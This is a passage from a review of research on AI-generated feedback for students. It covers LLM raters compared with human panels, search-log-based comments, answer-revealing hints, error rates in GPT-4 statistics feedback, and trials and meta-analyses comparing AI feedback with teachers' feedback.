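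At least one combination passed this test on 90 of the 103 criteria. Passing means that a model's ratings resemble the panel's, so a model that makes the same mistake as the whole panel will do well.

### The best of two hundred tries

Baumartz and colleagues picked the best combination for each criterion using the same answers they used to report its results. They replaced each rater with each combination in turn, about 200 attempts per criterion, and counted the criterion as a success if any attempt worked. Only 15% of all attempts kept or raised agreement.

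With that many attempts, some would probably succeed by luck. A university also has to choose its model and prompt before it sees the results. A fairer test would choose the combination using half the answers and measure its performance on the other half. The researchers call their results best-case and recommend checking a system against human ratings for each task and criterion before using it. The alternative annotator test has the same weakness, but it is less serious there because 42% of combinations passed.

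Agreement among the human raters was also a low benchmark, especially in economics. By the usual convention, an alpha of 0.8 is good and one of about 0.67 is just acceptable. Only 5 of the 31 economics criteria reached 0.67, and none of those assessed the quality of the argument. Three checked that the student had made a serious attempt, and the other two were overall scores.

On the energy-saving task, for example, the raters' alpha for whether an answer reached a clear conclusion was 0.035, barely better than chance. Putting the model GPT-OSS 120B on the panel raised it to 0.47. But the low figure seems to come mainly from one rater who judged differently from the others, so replacing that person with almost any sensible rater would probably have helped.

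The evidence is stronger in medicine, where 32 of 72 criteria reached an acceptable level and most concerned whether the answer mentioned something specific. In a task about breathing problems on Mount Everest, adding Llama 3.3 to the panel raised agreement from 0.61 to 0.91 on whether students had named the most likely diagnosis. Models seem well suited to checking whether an answer contains a particular point.

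No prompt was best for everything. The transcript of the raters' training helped most in economics, and asking about one criterion at a time worked well in medicine. Models specially trained on medical or financial text had no clear advantage. Llama 3.3, which performed best most often, dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

### A sound paragraph from an unreliable site

The original rubric had two criteria about the sources each student had consulted. Baumartz and colleagues left them out because checking them would have required giving a model web access, which could have exposed the students' searches. The study is therefore evidence about written reasoning only, and doesn't support the claim in a validity argument that the scores cover the whole skill.

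The models also produced scores, which still have to be turned into comments that a student can use. A "no" on "gives arguments for and against" is easy to turn into advice, but a coherence score of 1 out of 3 doesn't show the student which sentences contradict each other.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old has to find out whether energy drinks are safe for teenagers, and writes:

> Energy drinks are safe for most teenagers if they don't have too many. A small can has about 80 mg of caffeine, roughly the same as a cup of coffee, and lots of teenagers drink coffee without any problems. Some people are more sensitive to caffeine and may sleep badly, so it makes sense to stop at one can a day.

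The paragraph makes a clear claim, gives a reason, admits a drawback and takes it into account in the conclusion. But everything in it comes from one page on the website of a company that sells energy drinks.

A model that has only the text and a rubric about reasoning would probably praise the structure and suggest something like "Say how much caffeine is too much for someone your age." The student would go back to the same page to find out. The praise is fair, but the student also learns from it that opening one page is enough.

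A model that also has the search log could detect that the student typed "are energy drinks safe" and opened only the top result. If it could also check who runs the site, it might write: "Your whole answer comes from one page, and the company that publishes it sells energy drinks. Find out what a health agency says about caffeine at your age, and see whether the two agree." This feedback gives the student a reason to doubt the source and a way to check its claims.

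Even without a log, a good model might flag that the paragraph names no sources and generate a question about where the information came from. Teachers should include this instruction in the prompt. But the model still couldn't distinguish this student from one who had compared a health agency's advice with three news reports and forgotten to cite them.

### Comments based on search logs

Bishal's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Turku, *Developing a Data-Driven Feedback System to Support Students' Multiple-Source Learning Processes*, describes an attempt to give feedback on how students search. The system uses LearnNet, a closed learning environment in which students search a fixed collection of texts, bookmark useful ones, copy out passages and write an essay.

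LearnNet logs each step, and the feedback system turns the log into measurements, including how long the student waited before starting to search, how much the search terms varied, how many of the opened pages the student bookmarked, and how often they moved between their notes and their draft. A language model receives these measurements and the student's work, then writes a short comment with one strength and one next step. Its instructions forbid it to give away the answer.

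Bishal tried the system with two groups of 20 ninth-graders writing about energy. Although the system was designed to comment on how students worked, 116 of the 192 messages they received were about the essay. Another 32 were about the copied passages, 29 about the bookmarked sources and only 15 about the whole process.

Students reacted very differently to the feedback. One spent half a minute on the instructions, hardly used the sources and wrote quickly. This student received three warnings from the system that the text lacked factual support, but changed nothing. Another deleted the related text as soon as the system flagged a source as irrelevant.

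The measurements are hard to interpret. Bishal treats a quick start as a sign of rushed planning, but these students already knew a lot about energy, so some may simply have been ready to begin. Bishal checked the measurements by comparing four students' logs with what they wrote, but four students are too few to show that the interpretations are generally right.

A second model rated about a quarter of the messages as less well grounded in the student's work than Bishal wanted, mostly because they made unsupported claims about what the student had done or left out. It rated more than half as giving too much help, such as long lists of instructions or wording the student could copy. In a later rerun of the first group's data, a newer model cut the average wait from 22 seconds to 5, and the share of comments in the top two levels for usefulness rose from 30% to 54%.

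These ratings are weak evidence, since Chen and colleagues found that a model can favour its own feedback. Bishal didn't compare the ratings with teachers' judgements or test what the students learned. The students mostly liked the feedback when surveyed afterwards, but they seldom rated individual messages. In the second group, students rated only 5 of the 99 messages for usefulness.

LearnNet's collection is fixed, so its designers can know in advance which texts are relevant and reliable. If students searched the open web instead, a model would have to judge sites that nobody had checked, and the school would have to record the students' browsing.

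A simpler option is an AI coach that gives general advice on searching without a log of people's searches and clicks. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, tested one in a randomised trial with 261 adults, who had to answer a medical question such as whether traction helps low back pain. One group had ordinary search results, a second also had an AI summary, and a third had both plus a chatbot coach. The researchers had set up the summary to give a wrong answer when people asked the medical question directly. The coach refused to answer the medical question and suggested strategies such as leaving a page to see what other sites say about it.

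The coach did not significantly improve people's answers or get them to search more. Chatting took time away from searching, and many people wanted a quick answer rather than more questions. The trial was one short session with adults, so the coach might work better in a lesson where students expect to learn how to search. Bink and colleagues also didn't test a coach that could see people's searches, so the trial doesn't show whether access to a search log would have helped.

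### What five hours of teaching achieved

Hämäläinen and colleagues' study shows how hard it is for teachers to improve these skills. It involved 365 Finnish upper secondary students with an average age of 17. Of these, 196 had four 75-minute lessons on using information about sources, and the other 169 took their usual language course. The researchers did not assign students to the groups at random.

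In the first three lessons, the teacher demonstrated a strategy and small groups then used it to investigate a disputed health question, such as whether sleeping pills are harmful. Each group filled in a shared document with prompts about who had written each page and why. In the last lesson, the groups presented their findings. Before and after the course, each student did a search task alone on either vaccination or saturated fat, using 35 real web pages of varying quality.

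The table gives the percentage of the taught students whose scores changed substantially.

| Skill | Improved | Got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what kind of source is needed | 4.1% | 11.6% |
| Using source information in search terms | 24.6% | 18.1% |
| Judging credibility | 18.5% | 2.8% |
| Using sources in the written answer | 20.5% | 7.8% |

These percentages understate the course's effect. To count as improved, a student's score had to rise by about twice the typical spread of scores, so the table leaves out smaller gains. On average, the taught students did better than the others on every skill except saying what kind of source is needed. The effect sizes were 0.39 for judging credibility and 0.37 for using sources in writing, and the taught students used source information in their search terms about twice as often as the others.

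The students with the weakest skills at the start gained the most, but as with the SOPHIE trial, some of the gain may have come from low scorers simply doing better the second time. The researchers calculated individual changes only for the taught group, so it isn't clear how much of the pattern would have appeared without the lessons.

Students improved in every skill except the one that teachers covered only indirectly. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest that teaching students to consider sources in one part of a search may not help them do it in another. If so, good feedback on an essay probably won't do much to improve the student's next search.

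The course did not include systematic feedback from teachers, which the researchers suggest adding. The results therefore show the effect of the lessons, and a teacher's feedback might have achieved more or less. But five hours of carefully planned lessons produced large improvements in at most a quarter of the students, so it would be surprising if a few AI comments alone did better.

The groups' shared document also suggests a way to give a model better evidence without tracking anyone's browsing. A teacher could ask students to write down their search terms, who runs each page they used, and one reason to trust or doubt it. The teacher could then give the model these notes with the answer. Some students will fill in the notes afterwards to look more careful than they were. The teacher can catch some of this by opening a few pages and asking the student what they found there.

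## Feedback on written explanations

Unlike a role-play or a search, a written explanation is complete when the model receives it. But a useful comment has to address what the student thinks, and the model must infer that from a few sentences.

### What a good comment has to do

Xia, Yuruk and colleagues (2026), in *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning*, tested AI feedback on a chemistry task for American middle-school students. Four balloons have filled with gas, and students use these measurements to explain which gases could be the same:

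| Sample | Burns? | Density | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas A | Yes | 0.089 g/L | 180 cm³ |
| Gas B | No | 1.422 g/L | 270 cm³ |
| Gas C | No | 1.981 g/L | 35 cm³ |
| Gas D | Yes | 0.089 g/L | 269 cm³ |

Gases A and D could be the same because both burn and their densities match. Flammability and density help identify a gas because, under the same conditions, they don't depend on how much of it there is. Volume does depend on the amount, and students who don't know this may wrongly match B and D because their volumes are nearly equal.

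Suppose a student writes, "Gas A and gas D could be the same because they both burn." The conclusion is right and the evidence is true, but the student has left out density. This could be a slip, if the student compared the densities and forgot to mention them, or a misconception, if the student believes that any two gases that burn must be the same.

A good comment starts from the idea the student holds, treats a missing link differently from a wrong one, and prompts the next step without giving the answer. If the explanation doesn't show whether the student forgot the link or misunderstood it, the comment can include a question that would distinguish the two.

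Models have some ability to work out what students are thinking. *What Don't You Understand?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 explained why students often chose particular wrong answers in American national tests of mathematics and science. Its explanations agreed well with those of experienced science teachers. But explaining why many students choose a wrong answer is easier than working out what one student meant by an answer such as "because they both burn".

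### Three comments on one answer

Here are three invented comments on the student's answer. The vague one could go on almost any piece of work:

> Good start! Try to add more evidence and explain your reasoning in more detail.

The answer-giving one is accurate and specific:

> You're right that A and D could be the same, but you left out density. They both have a density of 0.089 g/L, and you can use density and flammability to identify a gas.

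The useful one leaves some of the work to the student:

> You're right that A and D both burn, and that's a good reason to suspect they're the same gas. But hydrogen and natural gas are different gases that both burn, so burning isn't enough to show that A and D are the same. What else in the table could you check, and why would it help?

The expert rubric for this task has five points. The student should state that A and D could be the same, that both burn, that their densities match, that flammability helps identify a substance, and that density does too. The student has made the first two points and perhaps implied the fourth. The vague comment doesn't point to any of the missing ideas, and the answer-giving comment supplies all of them. The useful comment directs the student to the missing evidence without naming it.

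The five criteria that Chen and colleagues used for comments on code, each worth up to two points, also separate the three:

| Criterion | Vague | Answer-giving | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises what is right | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Identifies the problem | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives useful guidance | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Doesn't give away the answer | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sounds like a person talking to the student | 2 | 2 | 2 |
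| Total | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The comment that gives away the answer scores 8, a total that Chen and colleagues generally found acceptable. But they also considered any comment with a 0 on one criterion unacceptable, and the total doesn't show whether a comment has a 0. They found that 79% of the model's comments scored 8 or more, but some of these could have given away the whole answer.

After the answer-giving comment, the student can copy the sentence about density and earn all five points on the next draft without working out the explanation. A teacher who reads that draft won't learn whether the student understands why density matters.

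The useful comment can also mislead. A student who doesn't understand volume may notice that A and D have different volumes and change a right answer to a wrong one. A teacher who sees this learns something important about the student's understanding. If the feedback comes directly from a model when no teacher is available, the student depends on the model to sort out the confusion.

### How often models give the answer away

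Under the strict definition in *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a tutor gives the answer away by directly stating any part of the final answer, or a key intermediate result, that the student was supposed to work out. Equivalent forms count too, such as telling a student who is working out 2 × 12 that it is 20 + 4. Confirming what the student has already written doesn't count, nor does asking a question or giving a hint that points in the right direction. In the gas task, telling the student that density is the missing evidence would therefore give away part of the answer, even without the number.

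Comments can also suggest the correct answer without stating it, as 29 of 222 AI comments (13%) did in *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026). In the same study, more than half of the comments designed to be positive lacked concrete guidance about what to change.

In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared models with people as teachers. The student was a small language model that reasoned step by step through problems. The teacher watched the reasoning appear and could step in once with a message. Four models played the teacher, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 50 people recruited online did the same on 30 brain teasers. In a second version, the teachers read all the reasoning before deciding whether to step in, and the models were also told whether the student's answer was right.

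The table shows how much the messages about brain teasers revealed.

| Share of messages that | People, watching | Models, watching | People, after reading it all | Models, after reading it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% | 6.7% | 10.2% |
| Nearly revealed the solution | 29.7% | 45.1% | 14.3% | 51.2% |

Feedback on a finished explanation is more like the second version. In that version, the models gave the full solution only slightly more often than people did, but came close to giving it more than three times as often.

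After reading everything, the models also never stepped in on the six brain teasers that the student had solved. People stepped in 40% of the time, sometimes to praise the student and sometimes to point out a flawed step that happened to lead to the right answer. Six puzzles are very few, but the difference matters for feedback on explanations. The student who wrote about gases A and D reached the right conclusion with incomplete reasoning, and a model that mainly checks the conclusion may give no feedback on that answer.

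The models' help raised the simulated student's accuracy on the same problem by about 20 percentage points but did not reliably change its accuracy on related problems. A simulated student doesn't get bored or discouraged, and the people in the study weren't necessarily teachers, so the results are better evidence of how models tend to help than of how that help affects real students.

Chen and colleagues think withholding the answer matters most on a first attempt, and that a student who is still stuck after several attempts may need a more direct explanation. One teaching assistant in their study lost points mainly for comments that revealed too much for a first attempt but would have suited a later one. A model can make this distinction only if the prompt includes the student's earlier attempts, or at least the number of them.

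### Explaining what went wrong

Hiding the answer is of little use if the comment doesn't make the mistake clear. Seßler, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Feedback with AI*, compared feedback from a model, teachers and science education experts on this and other qualities. The feedback was on write-ups by German students aged 10 to 12 of experiments on either what yeast needs to produce carbon dioxide or what makes the scales of a pine cone close.

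The 40 write-ups contained 109 errors, such as leaving out a control or combining two variables in one hypothesis. For each error, the researchers collected a comment from GPT-3.5, one from a teacher and one from an expert. Six of the 11 teachers were working in schools and five were in their last semester of training. The five experts were university researchers. Four raters with experience in science education then scored the comments from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

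| Quality | GPT-3.5 | Teachers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the goal | 3.48 | 3.20 | 3.53 |
| Explains the error in context | 3.05 | 3.52 | 3.62 |
| Suggests what to do next | 3.99 | 3.84 | 3.78 |
| Has a constructive tone | 4.18 | 4.18 | 4.42 |
| Uses clear language | 4.01 | 3.91 | 3.67 |
| Uses suitable technical terms | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.96 |

The overall averages were almost identical (3.78 for the model, 3.81 for the teachers and 3.83 for the experts). The only significant difference was in explaining the error, where the model did worse than both teachers and experts. Three of the six qualities concern language, so a model that writes well can get a good average even if it explains mistakes poorly.

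One student predicted that a pine cone closes when it is cold and dark. GPT-3.5 advised the student to concentrate on one variable and test cold and darkness separately. This was good advice, and the raters gave it 5 for suggesting what to do next. But they gave it 1 for explaining the error, because it left out why the hypothesis was a problem. If the cone closes in a cold, dark place, the student can't tell whether the cold or the darkness caused it.

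Explaining the error in context matters most because the other qualities depend on it. A clear, friendly suggestion doesn't help if it addresses a problem the student doesn't have. Even a correct suggestion may work only once if the student doesn't know the reason for it. The pine cone student could follow the model's advice and still combine two variables again in the next experiment. An explanation can also help the student notice that the model has misunderstood their work.

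The experts' comment on the pine cone hypothesis got full marks for explaining the error, but at 112 words it was about twice the ideal length for students of this age. The experts generally wrote much longer comments than the teachers did. A teacher with 150 drafts couldn't write that much on each one, and some students wouldn't read to the end.

The raters' scores for explaining the error also suggest that people and the model struggled with different mistakes. Scores for teachers' and experts' comments on the same mistakes correlated at 0.41, while the model's scores correlated at less than 0.1 with either. Seßler and colleagues see this as a reason to combine feedback from teachers and models. The low correlation also means teachers can't easily predict where a model will go wrong from what they find difficult themselves.

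The test was easier than ordinary feedback in one respect, because the researchers told the model and the people what the error was. In a classroom, the model would have to find the error as well as explain it. However, Seßler and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because it was cheap, and it was already well behind the best models at the time. A current model would probably explain the errors better.

### A rubric made from a learning progression

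Xia and colleagues used a much newer model, GPT-5.1, to test whether good AI feedback requires an expert to write a rubric for every task. A model might instead be able to write the rubric from a learning progression, which describes how students' understanding or skill typically develops and often includes common misconceptions. Experts can develop one progression and use it for many tasks, so this would save a lot of work for a teacher who sets a new question every week.

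The progression in this study concerned explanations based on evidence, and had four levels:

| Level | What the student does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Makes a claim with no evidence or unsuitable evidence |
| 2 | Makes a claim with suitable but incomplete evidence |
| 3 | Makes a claim with enough suitable evidence, but no reasoning to connect them |
| 4 | Gives a complete explanation based on evidence |

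The student who noticed only that A and D both burn would be at level 2.

The researchers randomly chose 207 of 1,200 answers to the gas task. GPT-5.1 commented on each answer twice, once using the expert rubric and once using a rubric it had made from the learning progression. The two prompts were otherwise identical, with instructions to acknowledge the student's answer, make any weakness clear, suggest a next step, prompt the student to reflect, and be brief. Two trained coders then scored the 414 comments from 0 to 2 on ten qualities, including scientific correctness, relevance to the student's answer and tone.

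The coders found no scientific errors in any of the comments, and every comment got full marks for correctness and terminology. The two rubrics led to no significant difference on the other eight qualities, the only ones the researchers could test for differences. The largest difference was in prompting students to reflect, where the expert rubric averaged 1.61 and the one based on the learning progression averaged 1.53.

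This is encouraging for teachers without an expert rubric, but the ratings were so high that it is hard to tell from them which approach is better. The average scores for the ten qualities add up to 19.3 out of 20 for the expert rubric and 19.2 for the learning progression. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the two sets of comments were equally good, especially when the scale leaves so little room for a difference to appear.

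High ratings also make it hard to check how reliable the raters are. The coders agreed on whether the guidance was clear for 97.6% of comments, but kappa was about zero because nearly every comment got full marks.

The researchers also didn't compare the AI feedback with feedback from teachers, who might have averaged 19 out of 20 on the same scale, or 14. The study therefore shows that the AI comments met the researchers' standard, but not whether teachers' comments would have helped students more. Both weaknesses are common in research on AI feedback. Seßler and colleagues' study is more informative because it included feedback from people, and because average ratings between 3 and 4.5 out of 5 left room for differences to show.

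Xia and colleagues' ten qualities also didn't include whether a comment gave the answer away. One of their examples is a comment that received full marks, written for a student who thought gases A and B could be the same because they share the same properties. Using the expert rubric, GPT-5.1 generated questions about which gases match in both flammability and density, and why those two properties are more useful than volume for identifying a substance. The student no longer has to work out which properties matter, a step worth two of the rubric's five points. The comment based on the learning progression also directed the student to density and flammability, but revealed less about why they matter. Rating whether comments gave the answer away might have shown a difference between the two approaches.

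The learning progression may also be too general to distinguish a missing link from a wrong one. A student who pairs B and D because their volumes are similar has used unsuitable evidence, while another may have given none. Both would be at level 1, but the first has a misconception that the comment should address. The model can still detect this in the answer, so the comment should not depend on the level alone.

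How researchers measure success can matter more than which model they use. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) reports tests of five AI tutors that tried to correct misconceptions in mathematics. Tutoring counted as successful if the student then solved a new problem. The success rate was 42.1% when the student's answer had to match the expected answer exactly, and 81.3% when a model calibrated against human judgement marked the answers from the same conversations. This difference was larger than the effect of anything the researchers changed about the tutors.

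### Mistakes that sound right

AI comments are more likely to contain scientific errors when a task is more complicated than comparing four gases. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined AI feedback on a mock exam in introductory statistics at the University of Munich. Seventy students answered up to 38 questions, some asking for interpretation and others for calculations or facts. GPT-4 wrote 2,389 comments using the lecturer's solutions and scoring guidelines.

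One of the researchers, who also graded the real exam, read every comment, and another checked those with possible errors. They counted anything that might confuse a beginner as an error, including a badly translated word, and found errors in 167 comments (7%), or more than two per student on average. Of these, 137 were on wrong answers. About 11% of the comments on wrong answers contained an error, compared with less than 3% of those on right answers, so the students who needed the most help were the most likely to get a faulty comment.

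Some errors were easy to notice. The model marked ten students wrong for correctly writing that people spent an average of 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income, because the lecturer's solution was 30 cents. Others were harder for a beginner to detect. In 30 comments, the model misread a variable that showed only whether a household had any children as the number of children. Herklotz and colleagues worry most about fluent explanations that are wrong, because students may absorb the mistake without realising it.

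The errors were concentrated in a few questions. The question about children and one about quartiles accounted for 64 of the 167 faulty comments. In 34 comments on the quartiles question, the model used the wrong table. Thirteen questions had no faulty comments. A lecturer who read a few comments on each question before releasing the rest would probably have found the worst problems, but a random check of the same number might have missed them.

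Students with the same answer also got different amounts of help. Three students who had left out the mode in a multiple-choice question about averages each learned that it was missing. One of them also got a definition of the mean, median and mode, while another got only a reminder to check all the options. A correct comment can therefore be much less useful than the one another student got for the same mistake.

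Most comments explained why an answer was right or wrong, but only 21% of those the researchers analysed in detail advised students on how to check or manage their own work. Teachers often leave this out too. Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser (2026) rated 979 comments in *Can students judge like experts?* and found that AI and human comments were about equally good, but that both were weak at helping students think about their own learning.

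Herklotz and colleagues didn't compare GPT-4 with a lecturer, because the course has about 300 students and the realistic alternative was no individual feedback. An error rate of 7% may be acceptable in such a course if students know the comments can be wrong. It would be harder to justify in a class whose teacher already reads every answer.

### What newer models have changed

In the earliest comparisons, people usually gave better feedback than ChatGPT. *Comparing the quality of human and ChatGPT feedback of students’ writing* (Steiss, Tate and colleagues, 2024) compared 200 comments from people with 200 from GPT-3.5 on the same essays by secondary school students. The people were 16 experienced educators who had three hours of training in giving feedback. The educators did better on accuracy, clear directions, tone and choosing the most important thing to work on. ChatGPT did better only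 at basing its comments on the marking criteria, and the differences were modest.

Choosing what to work on is especially important in formative assessment. The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, explains that this rating covered whether the suggestion suited the student's stage of development as a writer. A model can follow the criteria closely and still advise a struggling writer on a subtle weakness when the essay has no clear argument.

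Accuracy was a serious problem for older models. In a study that Chen and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 identified at least one real error in 28 of 30 faulty programs by beginners, but half of its explanations contained an incorrect statement. GPT-5.1 made no scientific errors in the 414 comments that Xia and colleagues examined. Some of the improvement comes from better models, but the gas task is also short and has a clear answer. Repeating the pine cone study with a current model would show whether the gap in explaining errors has closed.

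Newer models still seem less able than teachers to adapt their advice as a student's work develops. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) compares six models with expert teachers in three writing courses. Most models produced most kinds of comment, such as corrections, praise and requests for more detail, but in different proportions from the teachers. Between drafts, the teacher significantly changed how often they made five kinds of comment, while the best model changed three and some models changed none.

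AI feedback that differs from a teacher's isn't always worse, but a good comment on a second draft should take account of whether the student understood the first comment. If the student with the gas task adds that A and D have the same density but doesn't explain why that matters, repeating the question about the table wouldn't help. The next comment could ask whether two balloons of the same gas would still have the same density if one were twice as big. A model needs the first draft, the first comment and the new answer to write this kind of comment, so a teacher should include all three in the prompt.

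## Whether students learn as much as from a teacher

Many trials of AI feedback measure only how much students improve a draft after receiving comments, because students are revising anyway and researchers can collect the new drafts within days. To measure learning gains, researchers have to set a new task later that students complete without comments.

Feedback that helps students revise their work doesn't necessarily help them learn more. In a trial at the University of Michigan, students who got AI-assisted comments revised their work better than others but did no better on a later test.

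Results also depend on whether the comparison group got a teacher's comments or no feedback. A trial that compares AI feedback with no feedback can't show whether AI could replace a teacher's comments.

### Forty-one studies combined

*How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 4,813 students, that compared AI feedback with feedback from a teacher or classmate. In studies that tested students only after the feedback, the average effect size was 0.25 in favour of AI feedback. The confidence interval, which is the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.11 to 0.60.

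The average student with AI feedback would do better than 46% of the students with human feedback if the true figure were −0.11, and better than 73% of them if it were 0.60. Because the interval runs from a small disadvantage for AI to an advantage large enough for any school to care about, the result doesn't show that AI feedback is better or that the two are equally good. It does make a large average disadvantage for AI unlikely, at least for the tools and tasks in these studies.

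The prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, would be more useful to a school deciding whether to adopt AI feedback. It ran from −0.87, where the average student with AI feedback would do better than 19% of the comparison group, to 1.37, where that student would do better than 91%.

The estimate of 0.25 comes from only 12 comparisons in 11 of the articles. When the researchers removed two outlying studies, the estimate fell to 0.19, but the interval narrowed to between 0.01 and 0.36, which just excludes zero. The conclusion is not firm, because it depends on whether those two studies are included.

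Another 14 articles measured students before and after the feedback. The AI groups improved by 0.36 more on average, with an even wider interval (−0.37 to 1.10). Kaliisa and colleagues call these improvements "learning gains", but a rise between two tests doesn't by itself show that students did the second piece of work without help. In these studies AI also did better against teachers (0.72) than against classmates (−0.82), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. Kaliisa and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for teachers, but by their definition a positive number favours AI.

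The meta-analysis mostly covers older software. The researchers searched for studies in January 2024 and classed 20 of the 41 articles as using rule-based tools, such as Grammarly, and only five as using generative AI. Thirty-three articles were about language and writing, nearly all in higher education. The meta-analysis is therefore mainly evidence about grammar and essay checkers for university students, and only weak evidence about a current model's comments on a school student's science explanation.

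Kaliisa and colleagues describe the lack of a significant difference as "evidence that AI is no less effective than human feedback", but their warning elsewhere not to treat it as evidence of equivalence is sounder. Of the 11 studies they looked at that compared a teacher alone with a teacher and software together, six found a significant benefit from the combination on some outcome, such as test scores or engagement, and one found a significant loss.

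### Revising the same work

Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues, in *Teacher, peer, or AI?* (2025), ran a more direct test with 90 education and psychology students, among others, at the University of Zurich. Students wrote an assignment on a fictional school evaluation and then received comments from a teacher, a classmate or a customised GPT-4 with access to the lecture slides, readings and rubric. The researchers chose the source of each student's comments at random and did not reveal it to them. Because students can also learn by writing feedback, every student commented on a classmate's work.

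Students then had a week to revise, and four coders scored both drafts. After allowing for the quality of the first draft, the teacher's group averaged 3.04 out of 4 for argumentation and the AI group 2.59, an effect size of 0.82. For formal quality, such as correct references, the teacher's group averaged 4.64 out of 6, the classmates' group 4.65 and the AI group 4.17. The three groups did not differ clearly in the accuracy and coverage of the content, but with about 30 students in each, the trial could detect only medium or large differences.

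The students who valued feedback most gained the most in argumentation from the teacher's comments. Among students with the least positive attitudes to feedback, it made no clear difference whether the comments came from a teacher or AI. A teacher's better comments may therefore add little for students who don't value feedback.

The trial favoured the teachers in two ways. They had about 30 minutes for each assignment, and at that rate a teacher with 150 drafts would need 75 hours. All the students also waited seven days for their comments, which removed the main advantage of AI feedback, its speed. The delay made it possible to compare the comments themselves, but a school would be choosing between AI comments on the same day and a teacher's comments a week later.

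Also, no group revised without feedback, so some of the improvement in every group may have come from rereading the work. Weidlich and colleagues cite a study by Meyer and others in which students revised better with AI feedback than with none. Both results can be true, in which case AI comments help students revise, but less than a teacher's careful comments do.

Grion, Doria and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Artificial intelligence and feedback in university education*. They studied 238 trainee primary teachers at the University of Padua in Italy, who worked in 47 groups on a teaching project. They randomly assigned each group to feedback from two instructors working together, from OpenAI's o4-mini or from DeepSeek R1. The instructors then marked the first and revised versions of every project out of 30, without knowing which version they were reading or which feedback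 the group had received.

| Feedback from | Groups | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors | 16 | 22.69 | 27.44 |
| o4-mini | 15 | 23.80 | 27.67 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16 | 24.94 | 28.00 |

Grion and colleagues tested directly for equivalence instead of inferring it from the lack of a significant difference. They decided in advance that a difference of up to one point out of 30 was too small to matter, then checked whether the whole confidence interval fell within that margin. For o4-mini, the interval ran from 0.46 points below the instructors to 0.91 above, so its feedback was equivalent by this standard. For DeepSeek R1, the interval ran from 0.05 below to 1.18 above, which is enough to conclude that its feedback was not meaningfully worse, but not that it was equivalent.

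The weakness is that most scores were near the top of the scale, as in Xia and colleagues' study. On the revised projects, 91% of groups scored 27 or more. The one-point margin was strict for the first versions, whose scores had a spread of 4.6 points. But the revised versions' scores had a spread of less than one point, so even a difference as large as the one in argumentation at Zurich would have fitted inside the margin. The data on raw improvement were compatible with a difference of four or five points in either direction between the instructors and o4-mini.

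The study gives reasonable evidence that AI comments can help groups meet a standard that the course has made very clear. The students had helped write the rubric and studied an example of good work, and the models had the rubric and the course materials. The study gives much less evidence about what happens when students need to go beyond the rubric.

Students also have to act on the comments. Hargis, in *AI vs Teacher Feedback*, describes a trial in which Farrokhnia and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 graduate students to feedback from a teacher or from AI with one of two prompts, then looked at how they revised their essays. The paper's title, "Generative AI offers more, but students revise less", gives its main finding.

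The wording of feedback also affects revision. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, 321 Japanese high-school students retried multiple-choice biology questions they had got wrong. After a plain explanation that did not reveal the answer, 64% chose correctly on the next attempt. Explanations with added praise, extra knowledge or a checklist of steps led to significantly lower success, and the worst of the six designs reached 47%. The study did not compare these explanations with a teacher's comments. The researchers treat the figures as a measure of short-term support, which is sensible because a student who has ruled out one option is also more likely to guess correctly.

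### New questions after the feedback

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions*, tested students on what they had learned instead of scoring a revised draft. They recruited and paid American college students online. In a session of about an hour, the students took a pre-test, answered practice questions about using pictures and words in online lessons, and took a post-test. One group received comments from GPT-5 within moments, along with the most relevant lecture slide and an optional spoken explanation. The other received comments that educators had written in advance for the same questions.

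Both groups learned about the same amount, and students found the AI feedback clearer and more satisfying. But the educators' comments were fixed, so they could not respond to students' individual answers to open questions. The result is useful to someone who runs an online course with a bank of stock comments. It doesn't show that students learn as much from AI as from a teacher who reads their work, and the post-test came too soon to measure how much they would remember.

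A related trial raises a problem for the advice to withhold the answer. In *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 college students 13 practice tasks on the same subject. After a wrong answer, half of the students got AI feedback that included the right answer and an explanation. The others first got encouragement and a hint, and saw the answer only if they were still wrong.

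The students who got hints first found the feedback more encouraging and better for their independence, and reported more mental effort, but they learned less. This seems to be partly because some of them submitted answer after answer, since students who often needed three or more attempts did worse on the test. The participants were paid volunteers in a single session, with no teacher to notice who was guessing. Even so, the trial suggests that a hint works only if the student thinks about it, and that students can learn less from feedback they like.

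Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, separated revision gains from learning gains most clearly. The study involved 1,176 first-year students in 48 sections of introductory science courses at four universities. Each section was randomly assigned one of four kinds of feedback on written scientific arguments:

- comments from classmates
- AI comments straight away
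- AI comments after students had judged their own work against the criteria
- self-assessment, classmates' comments and AI comments together

Direct AI comments improved revisions more than classmates' comments did. But on a new task without AI, students who had judged their own work first, with or without classmates' comments as well, did better than those who had gone straight to the AI comments. Without a judgment of their own to compare with the AI comments, such as "I'm not sure my evidence is enough", students may simply make the suggested changes.

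Judging their own work also took students extra time and effort, and Ates acknowledges that this could account for some of the benefit. Ates's study had no group that received a teacher's comments. In Peñaranda's study, which had one, students who received instructors' feedback did better on both the revision and a new task than those who received AI feedback.

### Two trials in school physics

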